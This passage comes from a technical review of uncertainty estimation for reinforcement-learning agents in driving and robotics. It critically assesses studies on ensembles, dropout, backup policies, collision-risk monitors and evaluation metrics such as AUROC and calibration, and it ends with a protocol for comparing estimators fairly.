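The study trained each version with three seeds and tested each policy three times on three unseen junctions. The table compares selected versions that use the CVaR-based epistemic estimate. In the second column, "5 and 5" means five steps of advice followed by five without.

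| Version | Steps with and without advice | Share of training open to advice | Success, lighter traffic | Success, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN without advice | None | None | 67.0 ± 5.4% | 55.3 ± 6.5% |
| Single-step advice | 1 and 1 | 50% | 67.3 ± 4.3% | 52.7 ± 5.6% |
| Best version | 5 and 5 | 50% | 73.5 ± 4.8% | 60.7 ± 2.7% |
| More advice | 5 and 5 | 75% | 64.2 ± 3.8% | 47.1 ± 3.8% |

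The gain of 5 to 7 percentage points is uncertain. If only the three seeds count as independent, the difference in lighter traffic is about 1.6 standard errors. The best version was also selected from more than a dozen compared on the same test junctions, which tends to exaggerate its lead. The study does not compare it with an agent that received equally long advice at random moments, so the benefit may come from the expert's driving rather than the timing of the advice. The reported failure rate combines collisions, timeouts and leaving the road, so it doesn't show whether the agent crashed less.

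Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a guard that, after training, slowed the car to a stop whenever the aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a separate set of drives. This raised the best version's success rate in lighter traffic from 73.5% to 76%. The Wasserstein version reached 71% with the guard, slightly less than the 72.6% that one of its settings had reached without it.

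### Rewarding drivers that confuse their neighbours

Marvi and colleagues use uncertainty to make the training traffic harder. In their simulator, 32 vehicles share one policy and learn by driving among each other. In each episode, half of them earn an extra reward for raising the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours:

reward = (1/3) Σ (Uⱼ now − Uⱼ one step ago)

where Uⱼ is neighbour j's uncertainty from five dropout passes. Rewarding the increase, not the level, prevents vehicles from earning points by following a neighbour that is already uncertain. After training, all vehicles drive normally and the policy needs only one pass.

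The study trained four seeds per method and tested them on 10,000 unseen maps from Waymo's recordings. The score, the share of vehicles that reached their goal without a collision, rose from 99.29 ± 0.08% with ordinary training to 99.41 ± 0.08%, but the collision rate also rose, from 1.92 ± 0.19% to 2.25 ± 0.17%. The study reports a p-value below 0.05 for the score, but a two-sided test on its rounded figures gives about 0.08. The same test gives about 0.04 for the rise in collisions, so the evidence for more collisions is at least as strong as the evidence for a better score.

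The two measures also cannot share a denominator. If 2.25% of vehicles collided, at most 97.75% could have reached their goal without a collision.

The policy transferred better to other data. Without further training, it scored 99.12% on nuPlan, compared with 97.97% for ordinary training, and 82.39% on Argoverse 2, another set of recorded drives, compared with 78.03%. Collision rates barely differed (9.53% against 9.61% on nuPlan, and 9.84% against 9.66% on Argoverse 2), so the improvement came mainly from reaching more goals. Adding dropout to ordinary training lowered the Waymo score to 98.50%, so dropout alone did not explain the improvement.

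Marvi and colleagues also checked whether the uncertainty predicted failure. They sorted about 113,000 simulated vehicles into ten equal groups by uncertainty. In the least uncertain group, 1.01% collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain group. If the three kinds of failure rarely coincide, the most uncertain group accounts for roughly 40% of all failures, and a backup policy that acted only on that group would miss the rest.

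When the uncertainty was converted into a predicted chance of failure, the predictions differed from the observed rates by 1.4 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence by itself, because predicting the overall failure rate for every vehicle would also match on average. The rise from 1% to 15% is stronger evidence that the estimate is informative.

### Calling a learned recovery policy

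Shithil and Liu use their evidential network to protect a robot arm while it learns. The network estimates the chance that an action will lead to a safety violation now or later, with later violations counting for less. A recovery policy replaces the action if

predicted risk ≥ τ_risk, or epistemic uncertainty ≥ τ_epi

Like Kahn and colleagues, they measure the uncertainty before the sigmoid, so a confident-looking risk near zero can still trigger recovery.

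The truck's backup policy is a fixed rule, but a rule such as "stop" is not always safe for a robot arm that is pressing on an object. Shithil and Liu therefore train the recovery policy in advance on recordings of people steering the robot from near-failures back to safer positions. The learning policy regains control when it again proposes an acceptable action.

They tested the system on two simulated handling tasks and on plugging in a USB connector with a real robot arm, in familiar and altered conditions. It reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with an existing recovery method. They do not claim that it guarantees safety, and the results do not show how it would perform in traffic.

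The system checks the uncertainty of the proposed action but not of the recovery action that replaces it, although an unfamiliar state may be just as new to the recovery policy. The recovery policy also learned to minimise the risk predicted by the same network, without taking the uncertainty of those predictions into account, so it may have learned to prefer movements that the network wrongly rates as safe.

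## Testing whether the agent knows when it is unsure

An uncertainty estimate helps an agent only if it is high at the right moments. Studies often run together three properties that an estimate can have:

- novelty detection, if it rises in conditions unlike those of training
- failure detection, if it rises before the agent crashes or fails in some other way
- calibration, if its probabilities are correct, so that about 10% of the moments with a predicted crash risk of 10% do lead to a crash

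An estimator can pass one of these tests and fail another because it detects novelty but not failure. Suppose a camera-based policy trained in a city with red buses meets blue ones. Its networks disagree at every blue bus, even though the policy gives way correctly each time. They agree at a familiar blind corner where it crashes.

Suppose an estimator gives a crash risk of 90% before every crash and 60% at all other times. A threshold of 75% would catch every crash without a false alarm, but if only one approach in a hundred ends in a crash, the estimator's probabilities are far too high. At that crash rate, an estimator that always gives 1% is calibrated on average, but it is useless as a warning because it gives the same risk whether or not a crash is coming.

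An agent can detect unfamiliar conditions and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose an agent never encountered fog in training, and its estimated crash probability rises from 1% to 30% when it drives in fog. The agent has detected the change, but if it then crashes on 3% of its approaches, its estimate is ten times too high.

Which property matters depends on how the uncertainty estimate is used. Finding situations to add to the training data requires novelty detection. Using a threshold to trigger a backup policy requires failure detection, and weighing the risk of a crash against seconds of delay requires calibrated probabilities.

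### Changing the conditions after training

The simplest test of novelty detection is to train an agent in one set of conditions, change them, and check whether its uncertainty rises. Lütjens and colleagues trained their agent with a single moving obstacle that cooperated in avoiding collisions, then degraded the agent's observations in four ways. They compared its collisions with those of a baseline agent whose objective had no penalty for uncertainty.

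| Condition | Change | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | None | 0.363 | Similar |
| Added noise | Random errors in position and velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s | 0.820 | Fewer |
| Masked velocity | Obstacle's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| Dropped observations | Each observation missing with a probability of 20% | 1.93 | Similar |
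| Masked position | Obstacle's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty figure is the variance in the predicted collision probability, summed over the agent's 11 candidate movements. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25 and the sum cannot exceed about 2.75. A sum of 2.41 therefore means the predictions were split almost evenly between a near-certain collision and no collision. Each figure is an average over 20 sessions of 50 episodes, with a standard deviation below 0.14, so chance does not explain the increases.

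A larger rise in uncertainty did not mean a larger benefit. When observations were dropped, uncertainty rose more than fivefold, but the uncertainty-aware agent did not crash less than the baseline, although the baseline took longer to reach its goal. Noise raised uncertainty the least, yet the uncertainty-aware agent crashed less than the baseline.

The two agents also differed in how they were trained. Lütjens and colleagues kept the baseline's uncertainty weight at zero throughout training, whereas the uncertainty-aware agent started with a negative weight that made it explore. Some of the uncertainty-aware agent's advantage may come from that exploration. Training both agents the same way, then setting the baseline's weight to zero, would have isolated the effect of caution during the test.

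An agent that avoids obstacles also needs to know which of its predictions are uncertain. In a simpler experiment, Lütjens and colleagues trained a network only on obstacles to the right of the agent, then placed one on the left. The network wrongly predicted that some headings into the obstacle were safe, but its uncertainty was high for those headings and low for others. A controller that penalises uncertainty would steer away from the obstacle despite the wrong predictions.

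#### When the uncertainty did not rise

In a further test, Lütjens and colleagues replaced the cooperative obstacle with an uncooperative one, the case that had motivated their work. The agent's uncertainty did not rise significantly, and they offer two explanations for this.

One possible explanation is that the uncooperative obstacle's behaviour was not new to the network. A cooperative obstacle also moves in a straight line while it is far from the agent, so similar movement had appeared many times in training. Behaviour that seems new to a person may be well within what the network has learned to handle. The other possible explanation is that the behaviour was new but the estimator failed to detect this, because dropout tends to produce overconfident estimates.

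These explanations have opposite consequences for safety. Collision rates would help to distinguish them, but Lütjens and colleagues report none for this test. The agent's low uncertainty was justified if it avoided uncooperative obstacles as reliably as cooperative ones, but the estimator had failed if the agent hit them more often.

#### Faster cars at the truck's junction

After training the agent, Hoel and colleagues left the sensors unchanged and raised the top speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 to 25 m/s. They started the truck near the junction at 7 m/s with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not add aleatoric uncertainty.

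Without an epistemic threshold, the RPF agent collided significantly more often as the cars became faster. A strict threshold kept collisions close to zero, but the truck then ran out of time more often. The combined EQN agent also avoided the increase in collisions when its epistemic threshold was strict enough.

An estimator that always reported high uncertainty would also replace collisions with timeouts, but it would do so in familiar dense traffic too. In that traffic, adding a strict epistemic threshold to an EQN agent that already had an aleatoric one lengthened the average crossing by only 1.7 seconds, so the estimator must have distinguished the familiar traffic from the fast traffic to some extent.

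Most of the extra timeouts probably occur because the policy wasn't trained with fast cars, not because there are too few safe gaps. The truck needs 6.2 seconds to clear the crossing road from a standstill. In that time, a car at 25 m/s covers 155 metres, which is within the truck's 200-metre view. If cars enter as often as before, gaps of 6.2 seconds are about as common, and a policy trained with fast cars could use them.

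Fast cars are both unfamiliar and more dangerous, so this experiment cannot separate novelty detection from failure detection. Cars that always stopped for the truck would be unfamiliar but harmless, so testing with them would show whether novelty alone triggers the estimator's alarm.

In the experiment, the number of networks and the strength β of their fixed random parts had little effect on driving in familiar traffic, but they determined how well the agent detected dangerous situations among the fast cars. A developer who tuned them on familiar traffic alone could therefore choose an estimator that misses such situations.

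The threshold prevented some collisions even at 15 m/s. Hoel and colleagues suggest that certain dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks still give different outputs for them.

### Scoring the warnings

Shift tests compare averages between conditions. To find out whether an estimate rises at the right moments within a drive, a tester needs to label each moment by what followed it. For example, if a policy gives a crash probability at ten moments and two of them lead to a crash, the tester labels those two as crashes and checks whether their probabilities were higher than those of the other eight.

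| Rank | Predicted crash probability | Crash follows? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | No |
| 4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 5–10 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | No |

#### AUROC and average precision

AUROC is the probability that a random moment before a crash has a higher score than a random safe moment. The two crash moments and eight safe moments form 16 pairs. The crash moment at rank 1 beats all eight safe moments, and the one at rank 4 beats six, so

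AUROC = (8 + 6) / 16 = 0.875

A random score gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so they can be variances or other numbers that aren't probabilities.

Average precision measures how many of the alarms are right. The tester goes down the ranking and, at each crash moment, calculates the share of moments so far that led to a crash. This share is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so

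average precision = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

A random score gives roughly the share of crash moments in the data, here 0.2.

AUROC and average precision respond differently when crashes are rare. If every safe moment in the table occurred ten times, the crash moment would rank above the safe one in 140 of 160 pairs, and AUROC would still be 0.875. But 20 safe moments would rank above the second crash moment, so average precision would fall to (1 + 2/22) / 2, or about 0.55.

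#### Calibration

To check calibration, the tester groups moments with similar predictions and compares the average prediction with the observed share of crashes. The top four predictions average 0.75, but only half of those moments led to a crash, a gap of 0.25. The other six average 0.175 and none led to a crash. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives a common summary, the expected calibration error:

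0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.175 = 0.205

Halving all ten predictions would halve this error to about 0.10 without changing AUROC or average precision, because the order stays the same.

Real tests need far more data than this, because a group with a crash risk of 0.1% contains only one crash per thousand moments on average. Calibration also depends on the traffic. If the probabilities are correct in traffic where one approach in a hundred ends in a crash, they will be too high in safer traffic, even if the ranking is just as good.

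#### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how much safer an agent would be if it handed over control in its most uncertain moments. Coverage is the share of moments in which the agent keeps control, and risk is the share of those moments that lead to a crash.

| Moments handed over | Coverage | Risk in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Top 1 | 90% | 1/9 = 11% |
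| Top 3 | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Top 4 | 60% | 0/6 = 0% |

Handing over two more safe moments after the first raises the risk in the remaining moments, because the agent gives up moments it would have handled well.

The driving results of Marvi and colleagues (2026) from the previous section give a rough point on a real curve of failure rate against the share of vehicles handed over. The most uncertain tenth of their simulated vehicles accounted for about 40% of failures. The overall failure rate works out to about 3.7%, and handing over that tenth would have left a failure rate of about 2.5% among the rest. The curve does not measure how the vehicles handed over would fare.

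#### Rare crashes and false alarms

A detector with good rates can still be wrong in nearly all its alarms. Suppose that 1% of moments precede a crash, and that the detector raises an alarm at 80% of these and at 20% of the others. In 10,000 moments:

1. There are 100 moments before a crash, and 80 of them trigger an alarm.
2. There are 9,900 safe moments, and 1,980 of them trigger an alarm.
3. The detector is right in 80 of 2,060 alarms, or 3.9%.

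If half of all moments preceded a crash, the same detector would be right in 80% of its alarms, but its AUROC would still be 0.80. When only 1% of moments precede a crash, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.8% for half of its alarms to be right. At one decision per second, a 20% rate means 12 alarms a minute in safe traffic, so a vehicle that braked at every alarm would brake every five seconds on average.

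### Ensembles and dropout on simple tasks

Two early studies compared uncertainty estimators on the same tasks, though not on driving. In the first, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019), agents learned to find a path across a 12-by-4 grid with a wall in the middle. During training, the agent always started in the left half and the goal was in the right half. In the test, the agent started in the right half and the goal was in the left.

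The researchers compared ordinary dropout, a version of dropout that learns its own rate, a bootstrapped ensemble, and an ensemble with a fixed random network. Epistemic uncertainty should fall in the familiar grid as training proceeds and be higher in the mirrored one. Both ensembles showed this pattern throughout 10,000 training episodes, and adding the fixed random network widened the gap between the grids. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training and at some stages was higher in the familiar grid than in the mirrored one, so no uncertainty threshold would have reliably separated the two.

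A possible reason, which the researchers take from earlier work, is that the spread from ordinary dropout does not shrink as data accumulates. They expected a learned dropout rate to solve this, but it did not.

The second study, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), used the estimates to flag a state as unfamiliar when its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the average for familiar states. It tested this rule on the grid and a simulated moon landing, each with increasingly strong alterations.

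The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of unfamiliar states that triggered an alarm).

| Estimator | F1 on the grid | F1 on the moon landing |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | 0.67 to 0.96 | Up to 0.90 |
| Dropout with a learned rate | 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.48 |

The ensembles' F1 scores rose with the strength of the alteration, while those of dropout followed no clear pattern. The low scores are worse than they look, because an alarm that is always on would score 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1) if half the states in a test were unfamiliar. The weakest ensemble therefore did no better than such an alarm on the mildest alteration of the grid.

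The labels partly explain this result. The mildest alteration moved the start and goal areas, each five columns wide, by only one column. In about 64% of the altered episodes, both start and goal therefore lay in columns where they could also have been in training. The test labeled all these states unfamiliar, so an estimator that correctly treated them as familiar scored lower. At the fifth step, where the ensembles reached 0.96, the areas no longer overlapped with those of training.

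The threshold is also too low for detecting rare events. If uncertainty in familiar states follows a normal distribution, about 16% of familiar states lie above the threshold and trigger false alarms. If one state in a hundred is unfamiliar, only 6% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every unfamiliar state.

In this study, as the grid became less familiar step by step, the agent's average return fell and the uncertainty of the ensemble with a fixed random network rose. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between two of the steps, even though the return also fell. These figures are averages for whole conditions, so they do not show whether uncertainty was higher in the episodes that went badly.

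#### What counts as unfamiliar

According to *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022), whether a state is familiar depends on how the agent was trained. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular training method, updates an agent only on data from its current policy. As the policy changes, the network can forget states it met early on and no longer visits. Bykovets and colleagues argue that such states should count as unfamiliar, even though they occurred in training.

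The same problem could affect the truck agents to a lesser degree. They train for three million steps, but the memory they learn from holds 500,000 experiences, so the earliest ones eventually drop out.

PPO also makes ensembles harder to use. The networks have to differ for their disagreement to reveal unfamiliar states, but as they diverge, the shared experience becomes less like what each network's own policy would have produced. Bykovets and colleagues tested several estimators on simulated robots and Atari games and found a trade-off between earning reward and detecting unfamiliar states.

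Agents using Masksembles struck the best balance, detecting unfamiliar states well while earning as much reward as ordinary PPO agents. Masksembles switches off fixed sets of units, rather than random ones as dropout does. The developer chooses how much the sets overlap, so the resulting networks can be nearly identical or almost separate.

The weak results for dropout on the grid may therefore not apply to every method that switches off parts of a single network. But none of these studies tests whether an uncertainty estimate predicts a collision in traffic.

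### RiskMonitor: predicting collisions from a planned path

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests failure detection on driving data. It follows Ferreira and colleagues, who argue in a survey that testers should judge safety monitors by the errors they detect, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous.

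RiskMonitor monitors an end-to-end planner, a network that turns camera images into a planned path, without changing the planner. It learns to predict whether the plan leads to a collision within three seconds. One version, RiskMonitor-T, uses the planner's internal representations of its own plan and of each road user. The other, RiskMonitor-G, also uses where the planner predicts each road user will be relative to the planned path.

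#### Most of the collisions are computed

The main test is open-loop and uses nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. A program compares the planned path with the positions that other road users later reached in the recording, and counts a collision if any of them comes within 1 metre of the ego vehicle.

This label covers much more than crashes. For UniAD, one of the four planners, it marks 8.1% of moments as collisions, while UniAD's own evaluation, which counts only actual overlaps, finds collisions in 0.61% of three-second plans. Besides the 1-metre margin, the label uses enlarged boxes around road users and applies to the plan before UniAD's built-in collision-avoidance step. The test also excludes the 23% of UniAD's moments that have no tracked vehicle.

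The results below are for UniAD. A random score would have an average precision of about 0.08. The last column gives the share of alarms that were correct with the threshold set to catch half of the computed collisions.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five planners: spread of the plans' end points | 0.60 | 0.11 | Not reported |
| Dropout: spread of the plans' end points | 0.64 | 0.12 | 13% |
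| Collision probability from the predicted paths | 0.76 | 0.17 | 19% |
| Rule: does the plan come too close to a predicted position? | 0.79 | 0.37 | 58% |
| Small network that reads only the plan's representation | 0.81 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Ensemble of five planners: votes using the rule | 0.82 | 0.43 | 59% |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.82 | 0.36 | 34% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.90 | 0.62 | 63% |

The spread of the plans' end points, the closest equivalent here to the disagreement used in the earlier experiments, hardly predicts collisions. One likely reason is that plans can differ without danger. On an empty road, one network may plan to cover 20 metres and another 30. Five networks can also agree on a plan that hits a car none of them has detected. The ensemble predicted collisions much better when each of the five planners voted on whether its own plan would cause one.

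The hand-written rule shows why one score is not enough. It has a lower AUROC than the small network but a higher average precision. The rule is usually right when the planner expects another vehicle in its path, but those moments cover only 45% to 61% of collisions across the four planners. It gives every other moment a score of zero, so it cannot rank them. To catch 70% of collisions, it would have to flag some of these moments at random, and only 11% to 19% of all its alarms would be right.

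RiskMonitor-G's lead over the other methods is fairly secure. When Xiong and colleagues resampled whole scenes, the 95% interval for its AUROC advantage over the rule on UniAD was 8 to 15 points. Its AUROC was significantly higher than that of every method it was compared with on all four planners, and its average precision was significantly higher than the rule's on three. RiskMonitor-T's average precision was not significantly higher than the rule's on any planner.

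Across the planners, 11% to 21% of collisions involved an object the planner had not detected. At a 10% false-alarm rate, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 18% of those with undetected ones. On two other planners it caught both kinds about equally often, so the weakness depends on how much information the planner passes on about objects it has missed.

#### Alarms per minute

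A single danger usually triggers several alarms in a row, so Xiong and colleagues also counted each run of consecutive alarms as one event. At a rate of one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G gave a warning for 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it gave a warning for 71% to 84%.

The test recordings total 50 minutes. A monitor that averages only one false alarm an hour would probably raise one or none in that time, so the test cannot measure a rate that low. By the study's label, the planners entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds in ordinary traffic, which is another sign that most of these episodes are not crashes.

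A second test used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images of dangerous situations. The labels again came from the planned path, but 50.4% of the moments were now labeled as collisions. RiskMonitor-G's AUROC was slightly lower than on nuScenes (0.87 against 0.90), but at the threshold where it caught half the collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct, compared with 63% on nuScenes.

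The share of collisions in the data is enough to explain this increase. On nuScenes, the 63% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%. With the same false-alarm rate and the same hit rate of 50%:

| Share of moments that count as collisions | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50.4% | 95% |
| 8.1% | 63% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The monitor's output is also not a calibrated probability, because collisions are overrepresented in its training data. Each of its four networks trains on all the collision moments but only a quarter of the others. If 8.1% of the original moments are collisions, they make up about 26% of each network's training data, and the training formula gives them extra weight. Xiong and colleagues leave calibration to future work.

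#### Collisions that the vehicle drove into

Only the braking experiment counts collisions in driven episodes. UniAD drove 1,000 runs in NeuroNCAP with its built-in collision avoidance on. When the monitor's score first reached a threshold, the vehicle braked to a stop and stayed there. The monitor had not been trained on the scene it was tested in.

| Danger | UniAD alone | With the rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
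|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle ahead | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The alarms came early enough to prevent many collisions, which the computed labels alone could not show. But every run contains a staged danger, so the experiment hardly penalises unnecessary braking. On the scenes used to set the thresholds, RiskMonitor-G raised a false alarm at 6% to 20% of safe moments. At two decisions per second, the same rates in ordinary traffic would mean 7 to 24 false alarms a minute, and the first would stop the vehicle permanently.

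With oncoming vehicles, RiskMonitor-T prevented more collisions than RiskMonitor-G, although it was worse at classifying moments in NeuroNCAP overall. A warning must come early to help against a fast oncoming car, but neither AUROC nor average precision rewards earlier warnings. The difference may also be due to chance, because the 250 runs with oncoming vehicles use only five scenes. If one scene went from no collisions to a collision in every run, the average would change by 20 percentage points, more than the 12 points that separate the two monitors.

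## How to compare uncertainty estimators fairly

The usual case for an uncertainty estimator starts from crash counts. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Agent A, which uses estimator X, crashes less often in a test than agent B, which uses estimator Y.
2. The difference is too large to be due to chance.
3. The agents differ only in their estimators.
4. If only the estimators differ, the agent that crashes less has the estimator that is better at recognising danger.

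The conclusion is that X is the better estimator.

The test supplies the crash counts, and the methods for sample sizes and paired comparisons can rule out chance. The assumption that only the estimators differ is much harder to defend. Agent A may also have a better driving policy, a better backup, more computing power or more tuning. Even if the agents are otherwise identical, X may raise more alarms, making A drive more cautiously everywhere. Any of these differences could give A fewer crashes even if X is no better at telling dangerous moments from safe ones.

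### Extra caution

Kahn and colleagues' robots slow down when their collision predictions are uncertain. A robot that is slow everywhere also crashes at lower speeds, so lower crash speeds alone don't show that the uncertainty estimate is good.

Three robots were trained, each guided only by a small greyscale camera image, and the speed of every crash during training was recorded. In the table, λ is the degree of caution, and a robot with λ = 0 ignores uncertainty.

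| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fly forward past a pillar | Fly around one obstacle | Drive in any direction without hitting the obstacle or the walls |
| Desired speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Flights or drives per training run | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Values of λ | 0 and several higher values | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
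| Effect of uncertainty on training crashes | Lower speeds | Substantially fewer, especially at high speed | 13% fewer at speeds above 0.6 m/s |
| Effect on the task | Slower learning, and too little speed if λ is large | Slower learning and a worse final result | Little difference |

The real-robot experiments provide weaker evidence than the simulation. A human pilot took over whenever the drone was about to crash, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision, so the number and speed of these collisions depend partly on the pilot's judgement. The car did crash at full speed, but with only two runs per setting, a 13% reduction could easily be due to chance. After training, both versions of the car completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision, so the benefit was limited to gentler crashes during training.

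#### Replacing the uncertainty with a constant

In the simulation, Kahn and colleagues also trained drones that used a constant in place of the uncertainty term, which made them more cautious by the same amount in every situation. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and these drones did worse at the task than a drone with no penalty. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance.

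In this control, a uniform penalty didn't achieve the balance between safety and speed that the uncertainty term did, at least at the values tested. Raising the collision penalty without using uncertainty didn't make training safer either. One likely reason is that a poorly trained network may estimate a near-zero probability of a crash in an unfamiliar place, so multiplying that probability by a larger penalty changes little.

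The values tested leave a large gap, however. The drone adds the constant to the network's output before converting it into a probability. An output of −12 means a crash probability of about 0.0006%, but adding 10 raises that to 12%, and adding 100 raises it to nearly 100%. With the largest constant, the drone therefore flew as if almost every path led to a crash. A value in between might have worked better. A fairer control would use the constant that gives the same average speed as the uncertainty-aware drone.

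Kahn and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty estimate responds to the drone's surroundings. The control doesn't fully establish this, because uncertainty also changes over time. It should start high almost everywhere and fall as training data accumulates, while the control's constant stays the same. A penalty that shrank on a fixed schedule would also make the drone fly slowly while its predictions were poor and faster later, without using any information about its surroundings.

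Shuffling the uncertainty values within each round of training would test this explanation. The drone would be equally cautious in total, but at the wrong moments. If it still crashed as gently and learned to fly fast, these benefits would not depend on the estimate's information about the surroundings.

### A better driving policy

An uncertainty estimator can change how an agent drives even if no decision rule uses its output. Hoel and colleagues tested four kinds of agent in dense traffic without an uncertainty threshold, so the estimates did not directly influence the test drives.

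| Agent | Training time | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one ordinary network | 12 hours | 4.0 ± 0.5% | 31.7 ± 1.1 s |
| IQN, one quantile network | 24 hours | 1.7 ± 0.3% | 33.0 ± 1.1 s |
| RPF, ten ordinary networks | 72 hours | 1.5 ± 0.3% | 38.0 ± 1.8 s |
| EQN, ten quantile networks | 96 hours | 0.9 ± 0.1% | 32.0 ± 0.2 s |

The EQN agent crashed about half as often as the IQN agent and crossed slightly faster. Averaging the EQN agent's ten networks probably cancels some of their errors. The two agents also explored differently during training. The EQN agent relied on its ensemble to try new actions. The IQN agent took random actions, on every step at first and on 5% of steps after the first 500,000.

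The IQN agent without a threshold crashed in 1.7% of episodes, and the EQN agent with an aleatoric threshold of 3.0 crashed in 0.6%. Of this difference of 1.1 percentage points, 0.8 come from EQN's better driving policy and only 0.3 from the threshold, so a paper that credited the uncertainty check with the whole improvement would be wrong. With the same threshold, the IQN agent, which is a single network, crashed in 0.5% of episodes, so the EQN ensemble's advantage disappears when both agents use a threshold.

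Adding an estimator can also make the driving worse. When Marvi and colleagues added dropout to ordinary training, the share of vehicles that failed roughly doubled. A backup policy triggered by that network's uncertainty would have to prevent about half of the failures just to match the failure rate without dropout.

### Backup, computing and tuning

Two agents with the same backup rule can still behave differently when it takes over. If the truck can no longer stop before the junction, its backup policy follows the agent's own choice, so an agent with a better driving policy also has a better backup.

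All four truck agents trained for three million steps, but training took 12 to 96 hours on a desktop computer, and the agents that took longer crashed less. These times probably understate the difference in computation, because Hoel and colleagues trained the networks of each ensemble in parallel. They also didn't try to make the code fast, so the times are only a rough guide to what each method requires.

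Longer training probably wouldn't have helped the agents that train faster, since their policies had already converged. But a developer could train four IQN agents in the 96 hours it takes to train one EQN agent, and keep the best. If their true collision rates vary by 0.3 points, as the results did between training seeds, the best of four would still crash in about 1.4% of episodes on average, compared with 0.9% for the EQN agent.

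A loose threshold would close the gap with a quarter of the training time. At an aleatoric threshold of 4.0, the IQN agent also crashed in 0.9% of episodes. It took 33.5 seconds to cross, only 1.5 seconds longer than the EQN agent.

Tuning can make a method look safer than a baseline even if changing the settings has no effect. Suppose a team tries ten settings of its own method, all with a true collision rate of 1%, and tests each on a different set of 1,000 episodes. Each setting should produce about 10 collisions, but the best of the ten will typically produce only about five by chance. If the team compares that result with a single run of an equally safe baseline, its method will seem to halve the collision rate. Testing the chosen setting again on new episodes would remove this advantage.

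Hoel and colleagues chose their settings by an informal search that started from published values, because a systematic search would have required too much computing. They show all their dense-traffic results, which cover six settings of the RPF agent and one of the DQN agent, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

### A protocol for comparing estimators

A fair comparison varies the estimator and keeps everything else the same:

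1. Train one driving policy and freeze it, if the estimators allow this.
2. Use one backup policy with the same braking limits and the same rule for returning control.
3. Give each estimator the same number of tuning trials and the same computing budget. Report the time it needs per decision as well as the training time.
4. Use separate drives to set thresholds at which every estimator triggers the backup equally often, for example in 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of drives.
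5. Run all the versions on identical test scenarios and check that the intervention rates still match.
6. Repeat the test with no intervention, with random intervention and with a simple time-to-collision trigger.
7. Report collisions, crossing times, timeouts and intervention rates for every version.

For the truck, the tester could freeze one trained policy, record episodes of it driving, and train every estimator on those recordings to predict the policy's returns. Reusing another agent's networks would be simpler, but their values estimate the returns from that agent's driving, so they could be wrong about the frozen policy even in familiar traffic.

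The intervention rate needs a clear unit. Two estimators might both trigger the backup in 10% of drives, one for 2 seconds in each of those drives and the other for 30. Over 1,000 drives, the backup would be in control for 200 seconds with the first estimator and 3,000 seconds with the second. The tester should match both the share of drives with an intervention and the total time under backup, or at least report both.

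Thresholds should stay fixed when the tester changes the traffic. If the crossing cars become faster than any in training, a good epistemic estimator should trigger the backup more often. Adjusting the thresholds so that every estimator intervenes equally often in the new traffic would hide the ability the test is meant to measure. The intervention rate in familiar traffic shows how often each estimator raises unnecessary alarms.

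#### Useful controls

Random intervention can be too weak a control. A one-second takeover by the backup has almost no effect when the truck is still 150 metres from the junction, whereas most of an estimator's alarms may come close to the junction. A stricter control is to replay the estimator's alarm times from one episode in another. This preserves the number, length and typical timing of the interventions but removes their connection with the traffic.

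The time-to-collision trigger tests whether an estimator adds anything to a formula that needs only distances and speeds. For the truck, the backup could take over whenever a visible car is due to reach the crossing point within a certain number of seconds of the truck. The tester would choose that number so that the rule triggers the backup as often as the estimator does. The rule cannot respond to hidden cars, so an estimator has the best chance of outperforming it at the blind corner.

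### Matching the intervention rates

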